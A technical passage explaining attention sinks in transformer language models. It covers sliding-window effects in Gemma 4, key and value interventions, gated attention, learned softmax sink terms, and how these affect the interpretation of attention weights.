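The same attention pattern has a very different effect in Gemma 4. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each token reads only from a limited number of recent tokens. After a large image, the question can't reach the text sink at the beginning of the prompt, and a few image tokens take most of the attention on the image instead. When Zhang and colleagues made the image small enough for the whole prompt to fit in the window, the share of attention on the image fell from 51–60% to 14–19%. Much of the rest went to the text before the image.

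These image tokens seem to take the place of the missing text sink, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths. They dominate the heads' output, and removing their contribution rotates it by about 48 degrees in the 12B model and almost 90 degrees in E2B. A high softmax weight therefore doesn't show whether a token contributes little, even if the token is known to work as a substitute sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) treats a sink as a null operation only if its value vector is also short, and tests this by intervening on the model.

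### Why one intervention is harmless and the other is not

In the four models with a reachable text sink, editing the image sinks' keys hardly changes the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, shrinking the main sink's value does clear harm. The two interventions change the heads' outputs in different ways, so these results need not conflict.

The key edit moves weight from the image sinks to the text sink, which has a similarly short value pointing in a similar direction, so the heads still write almost the same vector. Shrinking the main sink's value removes that vector without replacing it. In the table, the text sink's contribution is 38 to 66% as long as the head's output, so the heads lose a substantial part of what they write even though the value is short.

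Suppose the text sink has a weight of 0.6 and an image sink has a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have the same length ℓ and a cosine of 0.75. Moving the image sink's weight to the text sink changes the output by 0.1 × √0.5 × ℓ, or about 0.07ℓ. Setting the text sink's value to zero changes it by 0.6ℓ, more than eight times as much.

The key edit's small effect is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test. Zhang and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without the edit and found a KL divergence of only a few thousandths of a nat. In two of the models, the divergence stayed that small over reasoning texts of up to 192 tokens. Moving the sinks' attention to the rest of the image instead of to the text sink disturbed the output more, as we would expect if the direction of the replacement vector matters, though accuracy still hardly changed.

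### Gated attention and learned sink terms

Some newer models have another way to reduce a head's output. In gated attention, the model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the query position and multiplies the head's combined value vector by them before applying the output matrix. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this lowered the first token's average softmax weight from 46.7% to 4.8% overall, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21.

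The gates have to differ between heads. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that when all heads shared one gate value, the first token still received 30.1% of the weight. This would be expected if each head uses the sink to control its own output. The review cautions that the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model with 15 billion parameters, so it may not extend to newer designs or much longer texts.

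A second approach adds a learned number b to the competition in the softmax. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use this method, and the weight of source j becomes

exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the probability assigned to b and doesn't rescale the rest, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator.

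*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary softmax weights by a gate. If Z is the sum of exp(sₖ) over the real tokens, each new weight is the ordinary weight times

g = Z / (Z + exp(b))

The gate is the same for every source, so it doesn't change their ranking. It closes when every real token's score is low compared with b.

The learned term doesn't completely replace first-token sinks, which suggests that they may not be only places for unused attention. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that these sinks persist in GPT-OSS, particularly in the middle layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that, in a test of the same method, the learned term absorbed most of the unused attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of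 their final model.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that this happens because the learned term has no value vector, so a head can't use it to add a constant to the residual stream and continues to use the first token for that. This would support the view that the vector the sink writes has its own function. But gated attention doesn't supply a constant vector either, and it nearly eliminates the sink. Another possible reason is that b is the same for every query, while the first token's score changes with the query, which gives a head more control over how much it writes.

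These designs affect the three measures differently. If a learned sink term takes 75% of the probability in the head with three sources, the weights fall from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.175, 0.05 and 0.025. The length and projection shares don't change, because the output and every weighted written vector shrink by the same factor. Reporting the smaller weights shows that the head writes little, while rescaling them to sum to one hides this.

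With gated attention, the weights don't show whether the gate has made a head inactive. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that they still sum to one after the gate has acted. In an ordinary head, a weight of 0.9 on a first token whose value vector is short indicates that the head is almost inactive, but a gated head can be just as inactive while most of its weight is on a relevant word. The analyst therefore has to check the gate as well.

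If the gate is a single number for the whole head, it cancels out of the length and projection shares too. Many gates instead have a separate number for each coordinate of the value vector. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) points out that such a gate does more than shrink the output, since it can reduce some coordinates and leave others alone. The gate then has to be part of each written vector:

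vⱼ = (valueⱼ ⊙ G) W_O

where G contains the gate's numbers. The written vectors now depend on the query position, and both the length and projection shares can change even though the softmax weights are the same.

Both designs also remove one source of ambiguity in the projection share. In an ordinary head, adding the same vector to every written vector and subtracting it from the output bias changes the shares but not the model, because the added vector passes through the head unchanged. With a gate or a learned sink term, that vector would be multiplied by a factor that varies across query positions, so no fixed output bias could cancel it.
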